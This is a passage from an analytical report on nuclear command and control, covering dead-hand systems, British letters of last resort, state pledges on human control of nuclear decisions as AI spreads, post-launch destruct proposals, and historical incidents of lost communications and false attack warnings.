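The letters work as a deterrent whatever orders they contain, because the orders are secret. Suppose an attacker considers the four options on the Forces News list equally likely, and thinks a commander left to his own judgement would fire half the time. The attacker would then put the chance of retaliation at 25 percent plus half of another 25 percent, or 37.5 percent. That is more than the 10 percent needed to deter the attacker in the earlier example, who stood to gain 10 and lose 100. A prime minister who finds revenge pointless can therefore forbid it in the letter without weakening the deterrent, as long as nobody finds out. The owner of an automatic system who advertises its rules in advance does not have this freedom.

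A letter resembles the proposed American dead hand in that a leader chooses a response before knowing the circumstances. But a person reads the letter, and its authority depends entirely on naval discipline. British missiles have no coded locks, and Gower infers that each submarine carries everything needed for a launch. He also writes that the British military, unlike those of other nuclear states, has no formal role in deciding whether to launch. Yet a letter telling a commander to use his own judgement leaves the whole decision to a naval officer.

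### Four arrangements compared

The table sets these arrangements beside Perimeter as Yarynich and the 2001 chapter in Podvig's book described it, with a duty crew.

| Arrangement | What activates it | Evidence of attack needed | Who decides last | How to call it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Soviet or Russian leaders turn it on, usually in a crisis | Signs of nuclear explosions, and loss of contact with the leadership | The duty crew in a bunker | Leaders switch it off or restore contact before the command rockets fly |
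| American pre-delegation, 1959 to 1968 | Standing instructions, always in force | A confirmed attack, and failure to reach the president or the Joint Chiefs | A senior commander | Contact with the president ends the authority; bombers can turn back but missiles cannot |
| Emergency Rocket Communications System | A valid launch order reaches a rocket crew | None, because it only passes on an order | Whoever gave the order | A counter-order before the rocket flies; afterwards, a recall of bombers only |
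| British letters of last resort | A submarine commander concludes that the state has ceased to function | Prolonged silence on many channels | The prime minister, in writing, or the commander if the letter says so | A genuine order from a surviving authority before the missiles fly |

The American system relied on human commanders but did not always require more evidence than Perimeter. Perimeter needed signs of nuclear explosions, while an American commander before 1968 could in some cases respond to a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, and he held that authority even outside a crisis. American commanders had the advantage that they could consult one another, question reports and recall aircraft, but their system also gave more people the power to start a nuclear war. People out of contact can also misread their situation, as the officers of the Soviet submarine B-59 nearly did during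 the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

### What governments now promise

None of these arrangements used artificial intelligence, but worries about it have led governments to make public promises about nuclear decisions they once kept secret. The broadest promise is in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), which France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted that summer to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three governments promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. That covers the analysts who tell a leader about an attack as well as the crews who carry out the order. The Biden administration's nuclear review that October used nearly the same words.

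In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first joint statement of this kind by American and Chinese leaders. It covered the decision, but not the information used to make it or the launch that follows.

In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that artificial intelligence "should" not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. This provision, section 1638, is a statement of policy rather than a prohibition.

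The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, shows that the United States renewed its promise after a change of president. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would always keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. France restated the 2022 promise in its own report that year. Britain said separately in 2022 that it would maintain human political control of its weapons at all times. India and Pakistan have endorsed human control, but the association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

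China most recently said, in a November 2025 white paper, that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control. Russia has been more wary of specific language. In December 2024 it called human control an important constraint on weapons that use artificial intelligence, but opposed writing "meaningful human control" and similar phrases into international agreements because they lacked a clear legal definition. In its 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, Russia said that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in its nuclear forces, with strict oversight by the highest political and military leaders. That description fits Perimeter with a duty crew. It might even fit an automatic mode, if the leaders' decision to turn it on counts as their judgement.

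Military use of artificial intelligence has meanwhile grown. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the head of American Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that artificial intelligence was "now integral" to the command's mission. The commander was talking about analysing large streams of data. This doesn't break the American promise to keep people in the loop, but software now helps to inform those people.

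### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution, which is not legally binding, demanded human control and oversight over all nuclear command systems, including those that use artificial intelligence. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming that such systems would not on their own initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons.

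The General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

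Three of the opponents, France, Britain and the United States, had promised something very similar in 2022. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that they objected because the text did not reflect the potential benefits of artificial intelligence in nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did, and China abstained for reasons similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the text covered too few of the risks and ignored differences in how much states disclose about their systems.

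The United States objected more broadly, to a global regime that would centralise control over the technology. But Klare (2025) shows in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that its delegates were explaining their vote on a companion resolution about military artificial intelligence in general. The votes are stronger evidence that the nuclear states do not want other countries to set rules for them than that they have abandoned human control.

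The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for 2026. In early December 2026, 75 countries that had ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons ended a conference at the UN with a call to keep the weapons under human control, according to the Mexican newspaper Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers stayed away. In July, the Arms Control Association had found no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice.

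### What "human in the loop" leaves open

The phrase "in the loop" comes from conventional weapons. Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a human is in the loop if an operator has to select and authorise specific targets. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon can act alone but an operator can stop it. Neither term fits nuclear forces well. A missile crew turns its keys on a coded order and does not select targets, so under the 2012 definition the president and the planners might be the only people in the loop. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, notes that states broadly agree on human control but have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight.

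These promises have different implications for Perimeter. Suppose a Russian leader switches the system to automatic mode in a crisis and a warhead kills him an hour later. A Russian official could argue that a human controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the leader made it when he turned the switch. The wording that Biden and Xi agreed does not clearly rule this out. The 2022 wording does, because sensors alone would confirm the attack and machines alone would send the order. If a duty officer sent the order instead, the system would come much closer to meeting the 2022 standard. It would still fall short of the American policy of positive human action in carrying out an order, because silo missiles would launch without their crews. Russia has not committed to either the 2022 standard or the American policy.

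Many of the promises may also not cover Soviet-style systems because they are about artificial intelligence. Mennesson and Harjani use that term for systems trained on large data sets, not ones that follow pre-programmed rules. Surikov's sensor trigger and the earlier countdown plan, both of which the Soviet leadership rejected, would have followed fixed rules. The American law and much of the UN resolution deal with newer technology, although the Assembly's first demand covers every nuclear command system.

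Delegation is a larger gap, because a promise to keep a human in charge does not specify which human. Eisenhower's commanders, the general who would have carried out the plan to destroy both the Soviet Union and China, a submarine captain with a letter and a junior officer in a bunker would all satisfy it. The American promises concern decisions by the president, and it is unclear how they would apply if the president was dead and a general acted on standing authority. Britain promises human political control at all times, but after an attack that killed the government, that control would consist of a sealed letter from the dead prime minister. If the letter left the decision to the captain, no political control would remain. Researchers have begun to test in experiments whether an isolated officer would act as a real check.

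Outsiders also can't check whether a government is keeping its word. The UN resolution asks states only to share information voluntarily, and lets them withhold whatever might harm national security. The American record gives a good reason to want more. In the 1964 election campaign the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed, though he had approved it himself in March. Bundy urged Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson let the denial stand, and the instructions remained secret until historians began to uncover them in the 1980s.

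## Why a launched missile cannot be recalled and an activated system is hard to stand down

Generals, submarine captains and bunker crews can all use their authority by mistake. The mistake does much less harm if somebody corrects it before the weapons arrive, which was often possible with the bombers of the 1950s.

Strategic Air Command used a procedure first called "fail safe" and later "positive control". Bombers that took off on a warning flew only as far as a set point outside Soviet territory and turned for home unless they received a coded order to continue, so a bomber with a broken radio would return. After receiving the order, a crew would attack unless it heard a recall, so a bomber whose radio then failed would still attack. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a damaged bomber misses its recall for this reason. Still, on an eight-hour flight, a government that discovered its error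 in the first hour would have seven more hours to reach the crew.

A ballistic missile cannot turn back after launch. Its guidance system steers it only while the engines burn, about three minutes for a Minuteman. Over the next few minutes the last stage releases the warheads, which have no engines to turn them round and coast through space on a path fixed by their speed and direction at release. They climb to roughly 1,000 kilometres, then fall back and re-enter the atmosphere about half an hour after launch, a minute or so before they explode.

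### Destroying a missile after launch

A government could still destroy its own missile in flight. Test missiles usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile strays. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, an officer used such charges to destroy its boosters. The US Navy has also looked for a device that would detect an off-course test missile and destroy it without an officer, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves*.

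Strategic Air Command refused to put such charges on its operational missiles. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, a company blog post, quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser as saying the command feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight. It also quotes General Thomas Power, who ran the command until 1964 and thought a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let enemy agents "dud" the weapon.

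The physicist Sherman Frankel thought engineers could overcome this objection, and in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) he worked out how a post-launch destruct system might operate. During the first few minutes of flight, ordinary explosive charges could destroy the missile before it appeared on the target country's radar. But officers would rarely have time to detect a launch, establish that nobody had authorised it, and send the signal. Frankel therefore wanted a way to destroy the warheads while they were coasting far above the earth, when officers would have ten minutes or more to act. The warheads would have separated by then, so each would need its own receiver. Two or three satellites in high orbit could relay the signal to most flight paths, using a transmitter of no more than 12 watts.

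The target country would also have to believe that the warhead had been destroyed, or it might launch its own missiles. Frankel worried that somebody could stage a conventional explosion that left the warhead intact. A very small nuclear explosion would be more convincing because it gives off X-rays that satellites can detect. That might satisfy experts, but setting off a nuclear weapon in space is a poor way to calm a government already watching for a nuclear attack.

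The superpowers had already agreed in 1971 that if an accident involved one of their nuclear weapons, the country that owned it would make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". Frankel searched Air Force archives and asked defence contractors and former senior officials, but found no official study of how to do this to a missile in flight.

### Would an enemy press the button?

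To address Power's fear, Frankel proposed giving each missile a secret code, a random string of 32 ones and zeros. The charge would go off only if the receiver picked up exactly that code. There are about 4.3 billion such strings, and the receiver would accept only a limited number of attempts. An enemy who could make 100 guesses on each of 1,000 missiles would have about one chance in 43,000 of destroying even one.

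Officers would change the codes regularly and would have to send the new ones from the missile field to a control centre without a spy reading them. Frankel proposed using a key, a second random number that both ends already held. Suppose the code is 011010 and the key is 110110. The missile field compares them digit by digit, writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, and sends the result, 010011. A spy without the key can't work out the code from this, but the control centre compares it with the key in the same way and gets back 011010.

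A spy might still steal the destruct codes from a control centre. McGeorge Bundy told Frankel that the president would want to hear that there was no risk at all, so Frankel added a "disable code" that would permanently switch off the destruct receiver. A leader who had made an irreversible decision to attack would send it, making any stolen destruct codes useless. Senior commanders could keep the disable codes even after delegating launch authority, so that a control centre could still destroy a missile launched through a misunderstanding.

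This answers most of Power's objection, but an enemy might exploit a design flaw in the receiver without knowing any codes, and Frankel's calculation doesn't cover that.

Retired submarine commanders worried more that the device would make their weapons complicated and unreliable, although they preferred it to locks that would stop them from firing. The loss of reliability would probably be small. If the device wrongly destroyed one missile in a thousand, a force of 400 would lose 0.4 missiles on average, far fewer than it would lose to ordinary faults.

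A more serious problem is that destruct devices could make leaders more willing to launch on warning. Frankel expected the devices to make that threat more believable, because leaders would have about twenty minutes after launching to find out whether the attack was real. A directive Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 said the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", according to the National Security Archive. Destruct devices would have made such a launch revocable.

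But leaders who think they can undo a launch may launch on weaker evidence. The leader in the earlier example, who had no backup system, would launch once a warning seemed about 51 percent likely to be true. If a destruct device could undo nine out of ten mistaken launches, the same leader would launch at about 10 percent. At that level of confidence, nine launches in ten would be mistakes, and the device would fail to undo a tenth of those, so the leader would run a 9 percent risk of starting a nuclear war over an alarm that he would otherwise have waited out. Even when the device worked, the other government might watch missiles approaching for twenty minutes with its own missiles ready to fire.

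Post-launch destruct is therefore safer in a country that does not plan to launch on warning. It would suit the Dead Hand especially well, because after a false retaliation the leaders would still be alive and could destroy the missiles through satellites, even if the cable to the bunker was broken. In a real retaliation, nobody in the capital would be left to interfere. Leaders would have to act quickly, because once a command rocket began broadcasting they would need to destroy every missile separately. An enemy who had stolen the codes could also kill the leaders and then use those codes to destroy the missiles, unless the bunker crew held the disable code.

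Frankel recommended that both governments commission studies, but little seems to have followed in public. Amida's post, written more than twenty years later, still relied on his article.

### The BrahMos launch

On 9 March 2022 a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia, flew from Sirsa in northern India and crashed near Mian Channu in Pakistan. It travelled about 200 kilometres, as Kadidal and Gairola report in *Technical fault causes Indian missile to crash in Pakistan*. It carried no warhead and hit no civilians or military targets, and Pakistan did not fire back, according to Kimball's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (2022).

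At nearly three times the speed of sound, a missile covers that distance in about four minutes. Even with a destruct button, an officer would have had to understand what had happened and press it within that time, which is less than an American president has to decide on retaliation. India admitted the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022).

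A court of inquiry later blamed human error instead, finding that three officers had departed from standard procedure, and the air force dismissed them (Kadidal 2022). In a later court filing, the air force said that the missile's "combat connectors" had stayed plugged into a junction box, and that a convoy commander had failed to make sure that all the missiles were disconnected before a road move (The Defence Space, *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*). Unplugging the missile was evidently a safeguard that did not depend on anyone's judgement at the moment of firing, but the crew had not used it.

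Some Pakistani analysts reject this account. Ul Hassan (2024), in *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, doubts that the launch was an accident, and Kazmi rules an accident out and considers deliberate targeting most likely. India's change of explanation gives them some grounds for suspicion, but India had little to gain from firing an unarmed missile that hit nothing. Its government told the Delhi High Court that the launch had embarrassed the country and could have led to a warlike situation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. The government was defending its dismissal of one of the officers, so it had a reason to stress how serious his mistake was, but it had no obvious reason to make up the mistake.

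A system like Perimeter would not have responded to the BrahMos, because no nuclear weapon exploded. A system that responds to incoming missiles, like the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed, might have.

### Weapons that travel for days

A cruise missile flies under power all the way to its target, so it could change course if it received an order. Frankel suggested a signal that would make the missile disarm its warhead, turn towards an ocean or the North Pole, climb to where others could see it, and switch on a beacon. A longer journey leaves more time for such a signal, and Russia is developing two nuclear-powered weapons that could travel for days.

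Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, told Vladimir Putin that the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025. The Barents Observer's *No radiation measured in Norway* reports that Russia had closed a large area around the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya that day. Norwegian military intelligence confirmed the launch, according to Radio Canada International's *Norway says Russia launched Burevestnik missile from Novaya Zemlya in Arctic* (2025).

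Gerasimov's figures imply a speed of about 930 kilometres an hour. Hecla and Kemp of MIT reconstructed the missile from photographs and official videos in *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026). They modelled it cruising at about 970 kilometres an hour, which makes his claim believable. According to NPR's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026), the test was the first flight of a nuclear-powered aircraft if Hecla and Kemp are right about the engine.

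Hecla and Kemp expect the missile to be able to fly for tens to hundreds of hours. In a hundred hours at that speed, it would fly more than twice around the world. Almost nothing is public about how Russia would control it. Hecla and Kemp speculate that Russia might launch it early in a crisis, so that a first strike could not destroy it on the ground, or use it for a delayed attack after Russia's leaders had died, much like a dead hand.

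The danger would depend on what the missile did if it received no further signal. If it headed for empty ocean unless ordered to attack, it would be like a bomber under positive control. If it attacked unless ordered to turn away, it would be like the countdown plan that Soviet decision makers rejected.

To recall a Burevestnik, Russia would need a receiver that worked close to the ground, a code that an enemy could not imitate, and electronics that survived the reactor's radiation. Hecla and Kemp list radiation damage to the control electronics as one possible limit on the missile's working life. Recalling an armed missile would prevent a nuclear explosion, but the missile would still have to come down somewhere, and its reactor has no containment, so it would leave a radioactive wreck to recover. In August 2019 an explosion during the recovery of a test missile killed at least five Russian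 nuclear specialists.

The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reports that both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles and record their test data, flew to Novaya Zemlya in August 2026, possibly to prepare for another Burevestnik test. Their presence suggests that test missiles transmit data, but it doesn't show that a missile on a real mission could receive orders.

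Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo, is 24 metres long. Its latest test was announced on 29 October 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025). Putin said the crew had launched it from a submarine and started its reactor for the first time. He said only that the reactor had run "for a certain period of time", a much weaker claim than an ocean crossing. The *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine of a class designed to carry Poseidons, went to sea on 17 August 2026, according to Nilsen's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (2026). The navy had expected it to enter service in 2020. As late as November 2026, Cole's *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (2026) described technical problems and delays among the weapons Putin had announced in 2018.

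The Poseidon torpedo's reported maximum depth of 1,000 metres makes it hard to contact. Radio fades much faster in seawater than in the dry rock that suits a buried antenna. At 30 kilohertz, the skin depth in seawater is only about 1.5 metres. Russia also signals to submarines at 82 hertz, where the skin depth is about 28 metres, but even that signal would fall to a million-billionth of its strength by 1,000 metres. To receive a recall, the torpedo would have to come up at set times or trail an antenna near the surface. Russia hasn't said whether Poseidon does either.

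The military commentator Alexei Leonkov told Lenta.ru that a Poseidon strike was impossible to cancel. He was discussing the lack of any defence against the weapon, so he probably meant that an enemy could not stop it. He also said that Poseidon was for use after the main exchange of nuclear missiles. The article repeats an estimate that the torpedo would take about 90 hours to travel 10,000 kilometres. If the two sides agreed a ceasefire a day after launch, a torpedo that could not receive a recall would travel the remaining 7,300 kilometres and destroy a port about 66 hours later.

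### A stop order and a broken line

A backup command post treats loss of contact with the leaders as a sign that they may be dead. A communications failure therefore brings the post closer to launching and also blocks any order to stop.

This makes a stop order a weaker safeguard than it looks. The order matters most when the bunker has lost contact, and it cannot get through then. So even if the links fail for only one hour in every thousand, the order can fail much more often than once in every thousand times it is needed. Adding separate links makes these outages rarer, but it helps much less if one attack or power failure can cut all of them.

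A crew may also receive a call to stand down but be unable to verify it. An enemy who had killed the leadership would want to convince the crew that all was well, so a stop order needs secret codes just as a launch order does. If the only people with those codes were dead or unreachable, the crew might mistake a genuine call from a surviving minister for a trick. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer hiding in the Philippines, dismissed leaflets announcing the end of the Second World War as enemy propaganda. He surrendered only in 1974, after his former commander relieved him of duty in person.

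Leaders also can't be sure that a stop order has arrived unless the bunker crew replies, and the crew can't be sure that their reply has arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem and have proved that if any message might be lost, no number of messages can make both ends certain that they agree. Repeated messages over a working line bring them close enough to certainty, but if the line is broken, leaders can't honestly tell the enemy that the system is off.

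In the following invented crisis, a leader has authorised a bunker to retaliate without him, under the conditions usually described for Perimeter.

| Time | In the capital | In the bunker |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | The leader issues the preliminary command and authorises the bunker to retaliate | The crew receives the authority over a working link |
| 21:10 | Conventional missiles hit several communications sites | Contact with the capital stops |
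| 21:40 | The governments agree a ceasefire, and the General Staff sends a stop order | Nothing arrives |
| 22:30 | An enemy submarine that has not heard of the ceasefire fires a nuclear missile at a naval base | Detectors register a nuclear explosion |
| 22:45 | The enemy government explains the mistake, and the leader decides not to retaliate | All the conditions hold, and the crew sends the launch order |
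| 23:15 | Engineers repair the link | The stop order arrives |

All the crew's information is correct. The link is dead, the explosion is real and the leader authorised retaliation. If the command rockets take off at once and the silo missiles follow within ten minutes, the first warheads land at about 23:25, ten minutes after the crew learns that the war is over.

A submarine crew usually has more time to decide but may be out of contact for longer. If an American order set a launch time several hours away and the submarine dived to escape pursuit, the crew might miss a cancellation. A German submarine may have missed an order to stop attacking at the end of the Second World War. Admiral Karl Dönitz gave the order on 4 May 1945. The next day *U-853* sank the American cargo ship *Black Point* off Rhode Island, and nobody knows whether its captain had received the order. American ships sank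 the submarine a day later, killing its whole crew.

### Ending a war when units can fire on their own

To end a nuclear war, leaders on both sides must be able to stop their own forces. A successful decapitation strike removes the people who could do this and leaves the attacker facing units that nobody commands. Extra command posts make retaliation more certain, but they also make a ceasefire harder to carry out. If a government had a 90 percent chance of reaching each surviving post within a day, it would have about a 73 percent chance of reaching every post if there were three, but only about a 35 percent chance if there were ten.

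Returning forces to normal readiness would be dangerous too. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, in a crisis Russia could move mobile missiles out of their bases, send submarines to sea, load bombers with nuclear weapons and activate reserve command posts. To stand down, it would have to return the mobile missiles to bases whose positions the enemy knows, so neither side would want to stand down first. According to the same chapter, declaring a high alert can look like a willingness to strike. Keeping missiles dispersed after a ceasefire, even as a precaution, would give much the same impression.

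### Authority that expires and weapons that take longer to launch

One remedy is to give the bunker's authority a time limit and make the leader renew it regularly. In the example, a six-hour authorisation starting at the last contact would still have been valid when the bomb exploded, but a one-hour authorisation would have expired at 22:10, twenty minutes before the explosion, and the crew could not have launched.

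The objection is that an enemy could switch off the bunker by cutting its communications for an hour. But the leader would still be alive during that hour and could order a launch through any other working channel, so the enemy would lose the advantage of surprise by waiting. The objection is stronger if the enemy also killed the leader with conventional weapons and no deputy could take over in time. Even so, a short time limit with frequent renewal seems to have the fewest drawbacks of these remedies, because it limits how long a cut-off bunker stays dangerous without weakening the response to a sudden nuclear attack.

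Another remedy is to require a fresh confirmation before any launch, as with bombers under positive control. Requiring it from the leader would defeat the purpose of the Dead Hand, but it could come from a second bunker. If there are five bunkers and each has an even chance of surviving an attack, at least one survives about 97 percent of the time and at least two about 81 percent. Retaliation would still be likely enough to deter in most of the earlier examples, but the surviving crews would have to be able to communicate with each other. The second crew would help most if it had its own link to the capital, since a crew that had lost the same line and detected the same real explosion would probably reach the same wrong conclusion.

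In 1993 Blair called for an end to pre-delegated authority to use nuclear weapons. He also called for both countries to take all their nuclear forces off alert and store warheads separately from missiles and bombers. A missile that received a false launch order would then have no warhead.

Separated warheads are easier to destroy, however, because a few storage sites would hold many of them. It would also be hard to store warheads apart from missiles on submarines at sea. In a crisis, each government would have a reason to put its warheads back on its missiles first, and the other might see this as preparation for an attack. Separation therefore protects best against a mistake in peacetime, when Perimeter is supposed to be off. By the time a leader activated the system, the warheads might already be back on the missiles.

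A built-in delay between the order and the launch would keep some protection during a crisis. In the example, an hour's delay would have let the stop order arrive, if it could still reach the missiles. The usual objection is that silo missiles might not survive the wait. A country that plans to launch on warning could not accept even a short delay. One that plans to ride out an attack has already accepted the loss of many missiles, but the enemy might use the extra hour to strike the surviving silos again.

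Each of these changes would also take control away from someone who has it now. Blair warned that dismantling the doomsday systems would take more than a president's signature, because it would draw civilian leaders and the military in both countries into domestic political struggles.

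## Incidents of lost communications and false signs of attack

In the hypothetical crisis, a bunker crew launches because a communications link fails and a stray nuclear missile lands within eighty minutes of each other. No incident on the public record is as bad, but commanders have lost contact with their superiors, sensors and missiles, and instruments have falsely indicated attacks and explosions. These incidents are the best evidence of how people interpret silence and false signals before they know whether an attack is real.

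### When contact failed

Early on 24 November 1961, lights on a signal board at Strategic Air Command's underground headquarters in Omaha showed a fault at the radar stations that watched the Arctic for Soviet missiles. Officers tried to call the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs and found those lines dead too. They could think of only two explanations, an attack or an equipment fault, and both seemed unlikely. The Soviet Union had shown no sign of preparing a strike, although an enemy would have wanted to destroy the radars first. The lines had so many backups that in theory they could not all fail together. Fryklund (1962) told the story in *4-Minute Nightmare*, published in the Washington Star the following April.

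General Power ordered every bomber on alert to move to its runway and prepare for takeoff. The communication lines came back after just over four minutes, but Power let the bombers continue. Twelve and a half minutes after his order, half of the command's fleet was ready to take off, though no bomber did.

The backup lines all ran through the point that failed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards that people had counted as independent. The Pentagon would not tell Fryklund exactly what had gone wrong. The blog Disaster-Wise (2014) attributes the failure to a telephone technician's mistake at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs, while other accounts attribute it to an overheated motor there. The blog also reports that officers used short-wave radio to find out that no attack had taken place. In Fryklund's version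 the lines came back, and the two accounts may both be true. Officials had kept the incident quiet partly because they feared the public would think an error had nearly started a war, which helps explain why their version emphasizes the safeguards.

The main safeguard, positive control, was a good one, though. Even if the bombers had taken off, leaders would have had at least two hours to find out what had happened. Power could act on a suspicion without committing himself to an attack. A bunker crew whose only weapon is a command rocket has no such intermediate step.

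On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers cornered the Soviet submarine *B-59* in the Atlantic, not knowing that it carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. They dropped practice depth charges and hand grenades to signal it to surface. The United States had sent Moscow a description of these signals, but the Soviet captains seem never to have received it. To receive messages from Moscow, the submarine had to bring an antenna close to the surface, which the hunt made nearly impossible. After about four hours, with its batteries running down, *B-59* surfaced among the destroyers, and it later sailed home.

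Witnesses disagree about what happened on board. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on the submarine, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to make the nuclear torpedo ready. In Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, helped to calm him down. Some other veterans of the mission doubt that Savitsky came so close to firing. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead, firing their guns and shining searchlights, which the captain could have taken for an attack. Witnesses also disagree about whether the captains had spoken permission to fire if an attack holed the hull. American naval logs record the hunt almost minute by minute but contain nothing about what was said on board. Even in the most cautious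 account, the crew had lost contact with Moscow and had no way to tell whether the explosions around them were signals or an attack.

In August 1991 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, lost contact while on holiday at Foros in Crimea. With him were nine officers who looked after his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal with which he could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates what these officers and their superiors later told prosecutors. At 16:32 on 18 August all the officers' communications equipment failed except a radio telephone to a nearby exchange. The exchange told them only that there had been "a breakdown", and it stopped answering after five o'clock. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters who had come to force Gorbachev out, told the watch commander that this was how it should be and that the outage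 would last 24 hours.

In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev of the General Staff learned that evening that the link had failed for unknown reasons. At 7:45 the next morning, a duty officer told him that a rock slide near Foros had damaged the cable. Boldyrev doubted this explanation because he had just heard on the radio that an Emergency Committee had taken over the country. The officers left Foros with the briefcase that afternoon and flew it to Moscow in the evening with its memory erased. Gorbachev stayed cut off until the coup collapsed on 21 August, about three days after the lines went dead.

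Boldyrev said the whole command system was disabled without the president's terminal, but Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the Military-Industrial Commission, said the General Staff could still have launched a retaliatory strike without the president. Both could be right if Boldyrev meant the ordinary procedure and Maslyukov meant the reserve one. According to Tsypkin, operators in Moscow also deactivated the two other briefcases, which belonged to the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, both supporters of the coup. The heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force reportedly agreed to keep the plotters from sending them orders.

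This is the best-documented Soviet case, because prosecutors questioned the people on both ends of the line soon afterwards. It also shows a third possible cause of silence. Gorbachev was alive and the equipment worked, but his own security service had cut him off, and people in the chain of command lied about the reason.

On 23 October 2010 launch crews at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the American silo force, for most of an hour. A badly seated circuit card in one launch centre's computer had made the computer send signals out of turn, which disrupted the other centres on the same network. The crews took the centres off the network and restored contact step by step. The Air Force found no sign of sabotage, and said that an airborne crew could still have launched the missiles if the president had ordered it. Most of the details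 come from officials who briefed reporters in the following days, so the cause is reasonably clear, but the only account available was the Air Force's own.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes similar trouble in Russia, where the central command system periodically dropped into a neutral state and could not send orders. On a few occasions, single silos or whole regiments wrongly reported that they were in "combat mode", though the main system could still prevent a launch. Russian officials have repeatedly denied that the system was weakening.

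### When instruments reported an attack

In the early 1960s the United States set up optical sensors near about a hundred cities and bases to report the flash of a nuclear explosion before the blast destroyed the communication lines. Displays in command posts showed green for a working sensor, yellow for one that had lost its connection, and red for an explosion. On 9 November 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario blacked out much of the north-eastern United States, in places for about 13 hours. All the displays for that area should have turned yellow, but those for two sensors in different cities turned red because of circuit faults. The civil command centre for emergencies went on full alert, though the armed forces apparently did not.

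The story is known mainly from short summaries by later writers, and it is unclear how long the red lights stayed on. A single power failure produced both dead communication lines and false reports of nuclear explosions. Anyone who had treated the two as independent and multiplied their probabilities would have badly underestimated the risk of both happening at once.

A bomber crash near Thule in Greenland could have caused a similar false alarm on a larger scale. The Air Force kept a B-52 circling near the Thule radar so that, if the lines failed as they had in 1961, the crew could report whether the radar was still standing. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in the cabin of the bomber on duty. The crew bailed out, one of the seven died, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice about 12 kilometres from the base. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered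 plutonium, but caused no nuclear explosion. The radar kept working and people at the base knew at once what had happened, so nobody mistook the crash for an attack.

The political scientist Scott Sagan later worked out what Omaha would have seen if the bomber had hit the radar station. The radar's lines and the bomber's radio would have gone silent together, and if a bomb had also exploded with a nuclear yield, the flash sensors at Thule would have shown red. All three warning channels would then have indicated an attack on Thule, when the actual cause was a cabin fire on the bomber. The Air Force stopped flying bombers on alert with nuclear weapons immediately after the crash.

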